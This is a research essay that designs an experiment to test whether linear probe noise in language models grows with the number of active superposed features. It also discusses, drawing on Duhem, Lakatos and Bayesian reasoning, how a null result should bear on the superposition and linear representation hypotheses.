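In the language model, the prompts could describe a letter in a fixed format, and a probe could read whether the letter is in French or German. Each prompt has one slot for the language and 32 for other attributes. Every slot contains a single-token word, so all prompts have the same length and the probe always reads the same final token. The examples below have only four attribute slots.

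| What changes | First version | Second version |
|---|---|---|
| Density | Language: French. Topic: chess. Paper: none. Ink: none. Month: none. Summary: | Language: French. Topic: chess. Paper: blue. Ink: green. Month: March. Summary: |
| Content | Language: French. Topic: chess. Paper: blue. Ink: green. Month: March. Summary: | Language: French. Topic: golf. Paper: pink. Ink: black. Month: August. Summary: |
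| Co-occurrence | Language: French. Topic: wine. Paper: blue. Ink: green. Month: March. Summary: | Language: French. Topic: beer. Paper: blue. Ink: green. Month: March. Summary: |

To vary the density, researchers would fill 4, 8, 16 or 32 of the slots with attributes and put "none" in the rest. The attributes must differ between prompts, since constant features add no noise. Each slot could have a list of 50 words, chosen at random and equally often for French and German letters. The word "none" activates features too, but it does so in the same way on every prompt. (Repeating the experiment with another filler word would show whether the choice matters.)

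A variant of the dense prompts helps to separate interference from other effects of a crowded prompt. Four slots still vary, but the other 28 contain the same 28 attributes every time. These prompts have about as many active features as the ordinary dense ones but vary much less. Interference from the fixed attributes should shift the average readout without changing the separation. If the separation falls, the likely cause is something else. For example, the model may carry less information about the language to the final token when it has more to summarise.

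The content comparison keeps the number of attributes the same and replaces the word lists. Researchers would set the probe's threshold on letters about chess, blue paper and so on, then test it on letters that use the replacement lists. Superposition predicts an offset, which a new threshold should correct.

For co-occurrence, the common combinations are French with wine and German with beer, and the rare ones are the reverse. Each word appears equally often in both conditions, so only the pairing changes, but the words' overlaps with the probe can still affect the result. If "wine" adds 0.05 to the French readout and "beer" subtracts 0.05, the average gap between French and German letters is 1.10 for the common pairings and 0.90 for the rare ones, even if the model processes both in the same way. Researchers should therefore measure many pairs and keep those whose two words have nearly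 equal overlaps. Any remaining difference would have to come from how the model handles unusual combinations.

The table gives the predictions if the model adds features together and does nothing to correct the interference.

| Change to the prompts | Average readout | Spread | Separation |
|---|---|---|---|
| More attributes, different on each prompt | may shift | rises | falls |
| More attributes, the same on each prompt | shifts | unchanged | unchanged |
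| New word lists, same number of attributes | shifts | about the same | about the same |
| Rare pairings instead of common ones, equal overlaps | unchanged | unchanged | unchanged |

### Choosing the feature and the token

The language of a text is a convenient example but a difficult target. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) notes that a model may have to combine many small pieces of evidence to recognise French, which leaves a much less clear boundary than for a phrase such as "social security". If the evidence for French varies from one text to another, the readout will too, even without interference. Stating the language in a slot avoids most of this problem. Researchers could then repeat the test on letters actually written in French or German, to see whether the result holds for a feature with a blurred boundary.

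The probe should read the same token in every prompt because many features are closely tied to particular words. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) found that between 30% and 78% of the SAE features ranked highest as candidates for reasoning, depending on the model, layer and dataset, got more than half of their total activation from 30 tokens. If the probe read "green" in one condition and "none" in another, quite different features would be active for reasons unrelated to density. Reading one fixed token also avoids the effects of averaging or taking maxima over long prompts.

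In *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026) used one fixed prompt to study arithmetic in three language models. They always read activations at the "=" sign before the answer, where the model combines information from earlier tokens. The colon after "Summary" should play a similar role in the letter prompts.

But the model could leave the ink colour at the token where it appeared and never copy it to the final token. Researchers therefore also need to train probes for the added attributes and check that these can read the ink, paper and month at the final token. If they can't, the extra words probably haven't raised the density there, and the comparison doesn't test the prediction.

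### Estimating how many features are active

The number of filled slots is known exactly, but the number of active features is not. "Green" might activate one feature for the colour, another for ink and a third for words that are also surnames. This matters less for measuring how noise grows than for predicting its absolute level, which requires an estimate of k. If each attribute activates three features and almost nothing else varies, doubling the filled slots still doubles the density, and a plot of log noise variance against log density has the same slope as it would with one feature per attribute.

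*Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) shows why counting active SAE features, the obvious way to measure feature density, can mislead. Whoever trains an SAE chooses how many features should be active on an average input, either directly or through a penalty, so the count partly reflects that choice.

A wrong limit on the number of active features also changes what the SAE learns. In one of their artificial datasets, 11 features were active on average. An SAE limited to five mixed correlated features together in every direction it learned. Its mean squared error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for the correct directions under the same limit. Training therefore favoured the wrong directions, and a researcher who chose between SAEs by reconstruction error would have chosen them too. When the limit was too high, the SAE again mixed features, though many of its directions were still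 correct.

They propose measuring how much an SAE's directions overlap, because mixing makes the directions more similar. In the artificial data, the average overlap was lowest when the setting matched the true number of active features. For SAEs on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, the overlap rose sharply once the setting fell below about 200, and the features were also most useful for probing near that value. Many published SAEs use a setting below 100.

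In the 2,304 dimensions of Gemma-2-2B, the predicted separation is 4.8 with 100 equally strong active features and 3.4 with 200. Even 200 may be too low. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained an SAE with room for only half of the features in their artificial data, the best setting was 7.6 instead of 11, because the count included only features the SAE had learned. Their SAEs for the two language models had 32,768 directions, and the models may have far more features than that. For Gemma, the overlap was also nearly flat over a wide range of settings, so this measurement can rule out very low values but can't identify an exact one.

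Some types of SAE activate exactly the same number of features on every input, so they cannot show that one prompt is denser than another. An SAE with a fixed activation threshold is more suitable, but it can still miscount. Shi and colleagues describe an SAE feature for words beginning with "S" that did not activate on "short", where a feature for that word activated instead. One active feature then represented two properties, so the count was too low.

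Another measure comes from Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*. They calculate each SAE feature's share p_i of the total activation across a dataset, and define the effective number of features as

F = exp(−Σ p_i log p_i).

In small networks with known features, this measure correlated at 0.94 with the true amount of superposition. But it counts the features a network uses across all inputs, so it could stay constant when density changes. If 1,000 features contribute equally, F is 1,000 whether each is active on 1% or 10% of inputs, although the average number active at once rises from 10 to 100.

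A simpler estimate doesn't require SAEs. It is the sum of the variances of the activation's d entries across all French letters at one density, divided by the squared length of the difference between the average French and German activations. This gives the number of features, each as strong as the French–German difference, that would produce the observed variation. Unlike the activation's length, the estimate excludes everything that is the same on every prompt. It doesn't identify which features are active, but the k/d law depends only on the total.

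All of these estimates could first be tried on the artificial activations, to see which of them doubles when the true density does.

### Measuring the noise and predicting it from overlaps

The main measurements should be the average readout, the spread among prompts with the same language, and the separation, all calculated within each condition. Accuracy and AUROC are worth reporting for comparison with other studies, but they would probably hardly change.

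The slope of log noise variance against log density is 1 if all the noise is interference from the features that researchers vary, and lower if some of it has another source. For example, if interference makes up half of the variance at the lower density, doubling the density raises the total variance by 50%, which gives a slope of 0.58. If interference makes up a tenth, the slope is 0.14. A slope below 1 is therefore compatible with the k/d law, and fitting a straight line to the variance itself shows how much of the noise is constant. If the model has rescaled the activations, researchers should calculate the slope from 1/S² instead, because rescaling can hide the growth in raw noise.

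A stronger test is to predict the error on each prompt. This requires the representation vectors of the added attributes as well as the probe vector for French. To estimate the vector for green ink, researchers would run many pairs of prompts that differ only in whether the ink slot contains "green" or "none", and average the differences between their activations. The dot product of this vector with the French probe is green ink's predicted contribution to the readout. The sum of the contributions of all attributes in a new prompt predicts how far its readout lies from the average.

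If interference works as the theory describes, the predicted and actual deviations should match, apart from other noise. Suppose they match when 4 slots are full, but the actual deviations are half as large as predicted when 32 are full. Then something in the model, such as rescaling or error correction in earlier layers, would be reducing the interference on dense prompts. Comparing the deviations with the French–German gap on the same prompts would reveal rescaling, because rescaling shrinks both by the same factor.

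The measured overlaps would also help distinguish crowding from relatedness. Kumar and colleagues found that 78% to 91% of pairs of arithmetic concepts had directions more closely aligned than chance. Some overlap is expected there, because those concepts are all calculated from the same two numbers. The attributes of the letters should be much less related, so their overlaps with the French probe should mostly be near 1/√d. If a few overlaps are much larger, researchers should repeat the analysis without those attributes, since a few related ones could produce most of the noise.

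### Steering prompts of different densities

The same prompts can test steering. Researchers would subtract the average activation on German letters from the average on French letters, then add the resulting vector to the model's activations on prompts about German letters. An SAE direction would be a worse choice because an SAE with too low a sparsity setting mixes correlated features, so adding one of its directions may push the model towards several concepts at once.

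To measure the effect, researchers could continue each prompt with "The letter is in", add the vector at these last tokens, and compare the probabilities of "French" and "German" as the next word. They would repeat this at several strengths, from zero to about twice the natural difference between the two languages, using the same absolute strengths at every density. They would also need to check the density separately at these tokens, because a model about to name a language may no longer carry much information about the ink.

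If features interfere, the dose-response curve, which shows the share of prompts that switch to "French" at each steering strength, should rise more gradually for denser prompts. With the readout scaled so that German letters average 0 and French letters average 1, a model that answers "French" whenever the readout exceeds 0.5 should switch on half of the prompts at a strength of 0.5, whatever the density. But the readouts of denser prompts should vary more before steering, so some of these prompts should switch at lower strengths and others only at higher ones.

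| Active features (4,096 dimensions) | Strength at which 10% switch | Strength at which 50% switch | Strength at which 90% switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.70 |
| 400 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 |

Steering would therefore become less predictable on dense prompts, though not weaker on average. If the midpoint also moves, something else is probably involved, perhaps attributes that happen to favour one language or later layers that respond differently to crowded activations. Later layers are also unlikely to apply a sharp threshold to a single readout, so the prediction that the curve flattens is more reliable than the exact numbers.

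Researchers would also measure side effects by checking how often steering towards French changes the answer after "The ink is" from "green" to another colour, at each strength and density. At the point where the vector is added, it should shift the ink readout by the same small amount on sparse and dense prompts. The answer may still change more often on dense prompts, because more of their ink readouts are already close to a threshold. Measuring both the readout and the answer would show whether steering has become less selective or the model's answers have become easier to change.

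### Controls

Trained probes can learn to cancel features that appear in their training prompts, so the choice of prompts could determine the result. Researchers should train one probe on prompts with 4 filled slots, another on prompts with 32, and a third on a mixture, then test all three at every density. The average difference between French and German activations can serve as a fourth probe. Researchers should also keep half of the attribute words out of training. If the noise grows for the new words but not for the familiar ones, the probe has learned to cancel the familiar ones, and a test on those alone would have missed the interference.

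Three other checks used by Kumar and colleagues would be useful here. They shuffled the labels 1,000 times to find out how strong a pattern could appear by chance, which guards against overfitting, a danger with thousands of dimensions and a few hundred examples. They repeated every analysis with all activations rescaled to the same length, which shows whether a change in a probe's raw readings reflects more than the overall size of the activation. They also read five layers of each model. Several layers are necessary because a model may remove interference between an early layer and a later one.

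They also found that a probe can succeed by relying on a concept other than the intended one. Probes could read nearly every arithmetic concept, but in 81% of the cases they could test, the geometric shape they found for a concept seemed to come from related concepts. Random assignment largely prevents this in the letter prompts. For example, green ink occurs as often with French as with German, so detecting it doesn't help a probe distinguish the two languages.

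Random directions provide a baseline for both probes and steering. They are best drawn from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, so that they favour the directions in which the activations vary most. Uniformly random directions ignore these differences in variance, which makes them a weak comparison. If noise along the covariance-matched directions grows with density about as fast as noise in the French probe, the growth has little to do with French. For steering, covariance-matched vectors with the same length as the French vector show how much damage any push of that size would do.

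### How many prompts the test needs

The required number of prompts depends mainly on how much of the readout's variance is interference. For normally distributed readings, the logarithm of a variance estimated from n prompts has a standard error of about √(2/n), so the difference between two conditions has a standard error of √(4/n). To have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference at the usual 5% significance level, the difference must be about 2.8 standard errors. If the variance rises by a factor r, each condition therefore needs about

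n = 31.4/(ln r)²

prompts with the same label. The table applies this to a doubling of density.

| Interference as a share of the original variance | Rise in total variance | Prompts per condition |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 65 |
| 50% | 50% | 190 |
| 25% | 25% | 630 |
| 10% | 10% | 3,500 |
| 5% | 5% | 13,200 |

A study with a few hundred prompts could easily miss an effect of the size the theory predicts. Widening the range of densities helps more than adding prompts. If interference is 10% of the variance with 4 filled slots, filling all 32 raises the total variance by 70%, and about 110 prompts per condition are enough to detect that increase.

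Predicting individual readout errors from measured overlaps is even more efficient. If interference accounts for 10% of the variance, a perfect prediction of the interference would correlate at 0.32 with the actual readout errors, and about 76 prompts are enough to detect this. But the overlaps have to be estimated, and mistakes in the estimates would weaken the correlation, so most of the work would go into the paired prompts that measure each attribute's vector.

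Two things could make these sample sizes too small. A few very strong features would give the readings heavier tails than a normal distribution, which makes their variance harder to estimate. If the excess kurtosis were 3, the test would need about 1,600 prompts instead of 630. The result for French could also be unusual among target features. With 4 slots and 50 words in each, the noise depends on 200 overlaps, and their average square would differ by about 10% from one probe to another even if all directions were random. Newly filled slots might also contain words that happen to overlap more with French than the earlier ones. Researchers should rotate which slots they fill and repeat the test with a few dozen target features, treating the features as well as the prompts as samples.

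The test requires little computing. Four densities, two languages, and both fixed and varying attributes make 16 conditions. Each condition has 630 prompts of about 150 tokens, for a total of roughly 1.5 million tokens per target feature. A single GPU can run these through an 8-billion-parameter model in minutes.

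## What a null result would mean for linear representation claims

Suppose researchers run the letter experiment and find that the French readout is no noisier with 32 filled slots than with 4. This would count against superposition but would not refute it, because the prediction also depends on assumptions about the probe, the prompts and the network. It would count even less against linear representation, because features can have directions of their own without sharing dimensions.

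### Seven assumptions behind one prediction

Readout noise should grow with density if all of the following are true:

1. Activations are weighted sums of feature directions (linear representation).
2. The layer stores more features than it has dimensions.
3. The added features overlap with the probe about as much as random directions would.
4. The denser prompts have more varying features active at the token that the probe reads.
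5. The probe has not learned to cancel the added features.
6. Earlier layers have not removed the interference.
7. The experiment has enough prompts to detect the growth.

A layer can have more features than dimensions without having the overlaps that the test needs. Shi and colleagues point out that such a layer must contain at least one overlapping pair of directions, but not every feature has to overlap with another. The letter prompts use at most 32 × 50 = 1,600 attributes. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, French and all of these attributes could have directions perpendicular to one another, while a million other features share the remaining 2,495 dimensions.

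Someone who is 90% sure of each assumption, and treats them as independent, should be only 48% sure that all seven are true.

### Which assumption to blame

Duhem, in *Physical Theory and Experiment*, describes the same problem in an old physics dispute about polarised light. F. E. Neumann had assumed that the light vibrates parallel to a certain plane. Otto Wiener worked out that this should produce light and dark bands, found none, and concluded that Neumann was wrong. But Wiener had also assumed that brightness depends on the kinetic energy of the vibration. Henri Poincaré showed that Neumann's assumption fits the result if brightness depends on potential energy instead.

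The French physicist Duhem concluded that an experiment in physics can only count against a whole group of hypotheses. As Gillies explains, if several laws and auxiliary assumptions together imply an observation that doesn't occur, at least one of them is false, but we can't say which. In the example with seven assumptions, learning that at least one is false raises the doubt about each from 10% to only 19%.

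The philosopher W. V. O. Quine extended the argument from physics to all knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory*, Quine held that a person could keep believing there were brick houses on Elm Street whatever they saw there, for instance by deciding that they were on another street or hallucinating. He also thought that people normally prefer to make the smallest change to their least central beliefs. After a null result, researchers who did this would tend to blame the prompts or the sample size, whether or not the superposition hypothesis was wrong.

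Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who has to diagnose a patient from symptoms of the whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a watch apart and examine each wheel. Neural network researchers can work partly like the watchmaker, because they can record any activation, change it and rerun the model. This lets them check assumptions 3 to 7 separately. They cannot inspect the first two as directly, because nobody has a list of a model's features.

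### When rescuing a theory counts as progress

Scientists often save a theory by changing one of the assumptions around it, and this can be a good idea. When Uranus strayed from the orbit that Newton's theory predicted, astronomers kept the theory and proposed an unknown planet. John Couch Adams and Urbain Le Verrier calculated where it should be, which led to the discovery of Neptune in 1846. Astronomers later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an anomaly in Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan didn't exist, and general relativity eventually explained the anomaly.

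Lakatos's *Methodology of Scientific Research Programmes* gives a standard for judging such rescues. A change to a theory is theoretically progressive if the new version predicts an unexpected fact that the old one did not, and empirically progressive if at least one such prediction comes true. A series of changes is degenerating unless it is both. By this standard, proposing Neptune was progress. Proposing Vulcan was respectable because it made a new prediction, but that prediction failed.

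Lakatos, a philosopher of science, applied the standard to whole research programmes. Each programme has a "hard core" of central claims and a "protective belt" of other assumptions that its supporters are willing to change. For superposition, assumptions 1 and 2 would be the hard core, and 3 to 7 the protective belt. *Science and Pseudoscience*, a radio talk (Lakatos, 1973), criticised programmes that only invent explanations for facts already known. "The network must have corrected the interference" would be an explanation of this kind if nobody went on to look for growing noise in earlier layers.

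The linear representation hypothesis has already gone through one such change. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2025) split the hypothesis into two claims: each feature lies along a line, and activations are sparse sums of features. They kept the second claim and weakened the first to allow a feature to occupy a few dimensions.

The new version made a testable prediction. If a feature occupies a plane, a sparse autoencoder should learn a cluster of many similar directions within that plane. Engels and colleagues searched for such clusters in GPT-2 and found circles for the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century. Interventions in Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B showed that these models use circles of days and months to do calendar arithmetic. This was progress by Lakatos's standard, though others had already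 found hints of circular representations.

A null result would still be a problem if features were multi-dimensional. Engels and colleagues still assume that activations are sums of many nearly perpendicular parts. A feature that occupies a randomly oriented plane adds as much to the noise variance, 1/d on average, as a one-dimensional feature of the same strength. Noise should therefore still grow with the number of active features.

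### Checking each explanation

Each of the usual explanations for a flat result predicts something else that researchers can look for.

| Explanation of the flat result | What researchers should then find |
|---|---|
| The added attributes never reach the token that the probe reads | Probes for ink and month fail at that token, and noise grows at a token where they succeed |
| The attributes' directions do not overlap with the probe | Changing one attribute leaves the readout almost unchanged, while some other attributes do move it |
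| The probe cancels the attributes | Noise grows for words that the researchers left out of the probe's training |
| Earlier layers remove the interference | Noise grows in those layers, and later layers still carry the attributes |
| The sample is too small | The results are still compatible with the predicted growth, which appears in a larger sample |

Cancellation and correction cannot keep readout noise low for every feature, because the features' leverages add up to only d, the number of dimensions. A feature's leverage is low when other features crowd the same dimensions. If a million equally common and independent features share 4,096 dimensions, a feature needs about twice the average leverage to have less than half the predicted noise variance, and at most half the features can have that much. If researchers could choose 20 target features at random and vary a random selection of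 the others, the chance that all 20 had less than half the predicted noise variance would be at most about one in a million.

A flat result of that kind would be very hard to reconcile with a million independent features in linear superposition. The letter experiment can't provide one, because languages and ink colours are not a random sample of what a model stores. Sampling from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary would come closer to a random sample, but the dictionary is also biased towards some features.

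### How much each claim would lose

Features can be represented linearly without superposition. A layer with 4,096 dimensions and 3,000 features could have a perpendicular direction for each feature. A suitable linear probe would then pick up no interference, however many features were active, and the activations would still be weighted sums of feature directions. A null result would therefore weaken the case for superposition before it weakened the case for linear representation.

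A null result would not conflict with the existence of polysemantic neurons, which respond to several unrelated features and which superposition was meant to explain. Shi and colleagues show this with two perpendicular feature directions, each aligned with one neuron's axis. Rotating both directions by 45° makes each neuron respond to both features, but the directions stay perpendicular and a probe can still read either feature perfectly.

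A null result would support the claim that features are linearly accessible. If readout noise stays low as prompts activate more features, linear probes work over a wider range of inputs than superposition predicts, and people who use probes for monitoring would have one less reason to worry about inputs with many active features.

A null result would mainly undermine attempts to explain probe errors by interference between features. Those errors would need another explanation, such as a feature that does not lie along a single direction, so the result could indirectly weaken the case for linear representation.

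### What different patterns of results would suggest

If the noise is flat in every layer, for both familiar and new words, the interpretation depends on the measured overlaps. If changing one attribute barely moves the French readout, the attributes probably have directions perpendicular to the probe. That would be evidence against these features sharing dimensions, but it would be consistent with linear representation.

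Suppose instead that changing one attribute typically moves the readout by 1/64 of the French–German gap, as the k/d law predicts for 4,096 dimensions. If such effects add up, varying 32 attributes independently must produce more noise than varying 4, so a flat result would mean that they do not add up. Once researchers had ruled out rescaling, which shrinks the gap along with the noise, this would be direct evidence against the claim that activations are sums of feature directions. An error-correcting network could also produce a flat result, but then the noise should grow in some earlier layer.

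If readout noise stays flat as more features become active, but only in late layers, that would fit error correction, for which the plateaus around real activations already give some indirect evidence. But the later layers may instead represent fewer of the attributes, in which case probes for ink and month should fail there.

If the model corrects errors by thresholding, late-layer readings should form two tight groups, because thresholding removes small errors but cannot repair readings that have crossed the threshold. More prompts should then fall in the wrong group as the density of active features rises. The spread of readings could look flat despite this change, especially if researchers discard outliers.

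The average readout might shift with density while its spread and the separation stay the same. For instance, all the ink colours could share a component that moves the French readout by 0.02 whichever colour the letter mentions. If the same is true of every slot, filling 28 more slots moves the readout by 0.56, enough to push most German letters past a threshold of 0.5.

Such a result would show that some directions overlap, but not that the features that vary between prompts interfere with the French feature. It would support interference as an explanation for why thresholds fail in new contexts, but not for why probes rank inputs badly within one context.

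If readout noise rises with the number of active features but the measured overlaps do not predict the error on each prompt, the rise is poor evidence for superposition. One possible cause is that researchers measured the wrong overlaps. Garg and colleagues construct features whose representation vectors all point in nearly the same direction, although linear probes can read every feature accurately. They add the same long component to every representation vector and make the probes nearly perpendicular to it. If this component is three times as long as the part that distinguishes a feature, any two representation vectors have a cosine of about 0.9. The overlaps between representation vectors would then be a poor guide to the noise.

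The representation could also be curved. In *The Shape of Beliefs* (Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues, 2026), Llama-3.2-1B reads numbers drawn from a normal distribution and learns to predict more numbers like them. As the mean of the distribution changes, the activations move along a curve. Linear probes could tell nine means apart with 87% to 99% accuracy, depending on the layer. But a probe trained to distinguish a mean of 300 from one of 350 got worse when applied further along the curve.

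The direction that separates French from German might also change from prompt to prompt if extra attributes moved activations around a curved surface. If that direction turned by 60°, the gap between the two languages along the original probe would halve. The readout would then become noisier on prompts with many active features, even if no feature shared its dimensions with another.

Researchers could distinguish the two by writing each letter twice, once in a French version and once in a German one, with the same attributes. Interference adds the same amount to both readouts, so the gap between them should stay constant. If the direction turns, the gap itself should vary. (Rescaling also changes the gap, but researchers can remove that effect by comparing activations of equal length.)

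Noise in the French probe might grow with the number of active features while the dose-response curve for steering stays equally steep. The probe and the model would then probably decode French differently. Later layers might, for example, use a nonlinear decoder or get the language from a different token. Shi and colleagues place probes and interventions at different levels of a six-level scale, on which a successful probe shows that a decoder can access a feature and a successful intervention shows that the feature affects the model's behaviour.

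In this case, interference would still be a reasonable explanation for probe errors, but a doubtful one for the model's own mistakes. That would be a problem for accounts in which interference causes a model to get facts wrong or fail to combine two concepts.

A steering vector can also have bad side effects even when linear probes work well and the number of active features has not changed. Sarfati and colleagues tried to shift the mean of the model's predictions from 300 to 500 by adding a multiple of the average difference between activations for 300 and 700. When the mean reached 500, the predicted numbers were much too spread out, because the straight path had left the curve on which the activations lie. Steering along the curve kept the predictions much closer to the intended distribution.

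### A Bayesian example

Bayes' rule shows how far a flat result should change someone's mind. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a researcher gives a probability of 0.4 to superposition that neither the network nor the probe corrects or cancels, 0.4 to superposition that one of them does, and 0.2 to no superposition. The researcher then estimates how likely a flat result would be in each case.

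| Hypothesis | Before the test | Chance of a flat result | After a flat result | After growing noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected superposition | 0.40 | 0.1 | 0.09 | 0.67 |
| Corrected or cancelled superposition | 0.40 | 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.30 |
| No superposition | 0.20 | 0.9 | 0.39 | 0.04 |

Multiplying each hypothesis's starting probability by the chance of a flat result under that hypothesis gives 0.04, 0.24 and 0.18. Dividing each by their sum, 0.46, gives the probabilities after a flat result. Uncorrected superposition becomes unlikely, but some form of superposition is still more likely than not, at 0.61.

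A flat result would lower the probability of linear representation less than that of superposition. Suppose the researcher divides the 0.2 probability of no superposition equally between perpendicular directions and a nonlinear code, each with a 0.9 chance of a flat result. The probability of linear representation then falls from 0.90 to 0.80, while that of superposition falls from 0.80 to 0.61.

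A follow-up test could separate the two leading explanations. Suppose the researcher repeats the experiment in an early layer with new words, and expects a flat result with probability 0.1 under uncorrected superposition, 0.3 under corrected superposition and 0.9 under no superposition. A second flat result would raise the probability of no superposition to 0.68. Growing noise would lower the probability of no superposition to 0.08 and raise that of corrected superposition to 0.76. Corrected superposition can explain the first flat result whatever the follow-up shows, but it gains support only if noise grows in the follow-up.

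The 0.1 chance of a flat result under uncorrected superposition is correct only if the experiment would detect the growth in readout noise 90% of the time. If it would detect the growth only half the time, uncorrected superposition would still have a probability of about 0.3 after a flat result.

Growing noise is also weaker evidence for superposition if other theories predict it. The last column assumes that noise would grow only 10% of the time without superposition. If curved representations and other nonlinear effects raised this to 30%, the probability of no superposition after observing growing noise would be 0.10 instead of 0.04.

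### Commitments to make before the experiment

Saying in advance which assumption each result would count against, and what would change as a consequence, is more realistic than naming one result that would make a scientist give up the theory. Some philosophers have held that an honest scientist must name such a result. Lakatos thought this too strict, since scientists rarely give up a good theory over one anomaly, and are often right not to. Physicists recognized the anomaly in Mercury's orbit eighty-five years before they accepted it as a refutation of Newton.

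Researchers should first decide what makes the test valid. For example, if probes for ink and month fail at the final token, the experiment has not varied the density there, and its result should not count for either side. They should also choose the layers, target features, probes and method of measuring overlaps in advance, so that nobody can later pick the layer with the most convenient result.

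Researchers also need to define "flat". A lack of significant growth is not enough, because a small or noisy experiment will often miss growth that is there. Suppose the variance should rise by 70% between 4 and 32 filled slots, given the measured overlaps. Researchers could agree to call the result flat only if they can rule out a rise of 35% or more with 95% confidence. This would take about 275 prompts per condition if the noise is constant, compared with about 110 to detect the full 70% rise.

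Anyone who thinks error correction or cancellation could explain a null result by hiding the noise should say so before seeing the data, name the layer or the new words for which the noise should still grow, and agree to drop the explanation if it doesn't. Lakatos described tests as contests between at least two theories and an experiment, so supporters of curved representations, a rival to superposition, should also predict in advance how the gap between matched French and German letters will change.

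Finally, researchers should agree on the practical consequence. They could stop blaming interference for the errors of similar probes in that model if the attributes reach the token, the measured overlaps are of the predicted size, and the noise stays flat as more features become active, both in early layers and for new words. This is a smaller concession than giving up superposition, so supporters of superposition have less reason to refuse it.

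Researchers could still work on superposition after a null result. Lakatos thought it honest to keep trying to improve a degenerating programme, as long as its failures remain on the public record. Such programmes sometimes recover. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) recounts how Peter Urbach, with Lakatos's encouragement, judged environmental explanations of group differences in IQ to be degenerating. Thirteen years later, James Flynn reported large differences in IQ scores between generations of the same populations, which heredity could not explain.
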